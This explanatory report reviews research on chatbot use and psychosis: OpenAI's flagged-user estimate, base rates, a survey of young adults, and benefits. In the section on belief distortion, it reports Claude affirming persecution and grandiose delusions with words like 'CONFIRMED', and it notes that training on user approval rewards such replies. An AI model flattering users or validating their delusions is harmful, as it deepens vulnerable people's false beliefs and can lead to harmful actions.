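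Some of the 560,000 may not be ill. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. When a condition is rare, even a very accurate system can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 300 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. If the system catches 80 per cent of them, it flags 240 people correctly. If it also wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of everyone else, it adds about 500 false alarms. The total of 740 would be 0.074 per cent of users, close to OpenAI's estimate, but about two-thirds would be false alarms. These error rates are invented because OpenAI did not publish its own with the estimate.

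The estimate also misses people. Brooks spent three weeks absorbed in a mathematical discovery, and a system that screens for psychiatric emergencies might have classified his conversations only as mathematics. The attachment category covers people who neglect relationships, obligations or their own well-being for the chatbot, so it includes some compulsive use as well as emotional dependence. But someone who feels no affection for ChatGPT and cannot stop working on a project with it might fit none of the three categories.

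The message counts give a rough idea of how intense these conversations were. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million people sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If 0.01 per cent of messages came from 0.07 per cent of users, the people flagged for psychosis or mania sent an average of about four such messages a week. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true average could be anywhere from two to six. Most of these people were therefore probably not having such conversations all day, although a small number could have been.

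A weekly rate cannot easily be turned into a yearly one. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.07 per cent, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 3.6 per cent, if they were different people each week. The estimate also may not reflect the spring of 2025, when many of the best-known cases developed, because OpenAI made it after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model. At the same rate, a billion users would include 700,000 people showing signs, but OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods and users changed.

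### The missing background rate

To judge whether 560,000 is high, researchers would need to know how many similar people would show signs of psychosis or mania in an ordinary week without chatbots. The share of people who ever have a psychotic episode would overestimate this because it includes those who have recovered, while the number of new cases each year would underestimate it because it leaves out those who are already ill.

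The comparison group would also have to match ChatGPT's users in age. Among adults who gave their age, those under 26 sent nearly half of the messages, and the early symptoms of schizophrenia typically appear between the late teens and mid-twenties.

A rough calculation shows why the background rate matters. If 3 in 1,000 users have schizophrenia, in line with common worldwide estimates, ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would include 2.4 million people with the illness. Many would be well in any given week or would not mention their symptoms, but fewer than one in four would have to show signs to account for all 560,000. People with other psychotic disorders or bipolar disorder would add to the 2.4 million.

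OpenAI's estimate is therefore compatible with ChatGPT causing no additional illness, or with it causing many additional cases if most people who were already ill did not disclose their symptoms. Showing an effect would require evidence of a change, such as a rise in new cases of psychosis that followed the spread of chatbots and had no better explanation.

Hospital data have not filled this gap. The search of Danish psychiatric records could not produce a rate of harm, and counts of "AI psychosis" patients have a similar problem. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61 per cent of such cases at one large medical centre were people in their first psychotic episode. That matches the 17 of 28 patients in the Tennessee study, so it is probably the same result. To learn how risky chatbots are for people in a first episode, researchers would also have to count those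 who used them without getting worse.

### Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or grand spiritual identities with words such as "CONFIRMED". The study mainly measured potential for harm, because a chat often does not show what the user went on to believe or do. It also describes some users who adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated and then acted on them.

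The potential for harm was highest in conversations about subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health, and lower in technical ones. This fits the idea that users enter riskier conversations when they move from practical to personal subjects, but people who are already struggling may also be more likely to raise personal subjects. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and conversations with more severely vulnerable users more often had the potential to distort.

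For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they could not see whether a user who came to believe in a conspiracy had spent the previous months asking for help with spreadsheets. Their figures are percentages of conversations and cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's, which are percentages of users.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which is further evidence that training on user approval can reward the wrong replies.

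### Young adults at risk of psychosis

In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25, recruited through the website Prolific, about their use of AI and any psychotic symptoms (*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, 2026). Of the 846 who had used generative AI, 241 (28%) scored above the cut-off on a questionnaire that screens for early symptoms of psychosis. A high score is a reason for a clinical assessment, not a diagnosis.

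| Answer | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Typically spends more than 30 minutes a session | 13.3% | 10.4% (difference not significant) |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Sees AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Has discovered hidden truths about the world through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% |
| AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% |

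The risk score correlated more strongly with using AI for emotional support (0.33) than for automating tasks (0.15) or learning (0.14). People at higher risk were no more likely to have tried AI, but they used it more often and for more personal reasons. This would happen if chatbots worsened symptoms, if people with symptoms sought out chatbots, or if loneliness led to both symptoms and chatbot use. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. The two questionnaires also overlap, since someone who reports suspicious or grandiose thoughts in general is likely to report some about AI.

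Across both groups, 7.7 per cent said they had discovered hidden truths through AI, about 110 times the share of ChatGPT users whom OpenAI flagged for psychosis or mania. People can agree with a survey statement without conviction, distress or loss of contact with reality, whereas OpenAI was looking for emergencies. Such differences in what is measured can by themselves make estimates of how many people are "affected" vary a hundredfold.

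### Benefit and ordinary use

Most of the available data describe people who get practical help and show no sign of trouble. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to judge from users' next messages whether they were satisfied. By July 2025, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one. The ratio was highest for self-expression, which includes relationships and role play, at more than seven to one. For technical help, it was 2.7 to one.

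Anthropic found that people's language became slightly more positive during coaching, counselling, companionship and advice conversations, and it calls the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring. That is reasonable for low mood, although people may sound more positive later because they describe their problem first. The finding is much less reassuring about delusion, because someone who believes they have made a historic discovery may sound happier with every message.

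Diel and colleagues cite reviews and meta-analyses that found that chatbots have potential in mental health care. The studies in such reviews typically involve specialised chatbots, clinical supervision or added safeguards. They show that some people can benefit from confiding in a chatbot under those conditions, but most of the reported harm occurred when people used general assistants on their own.
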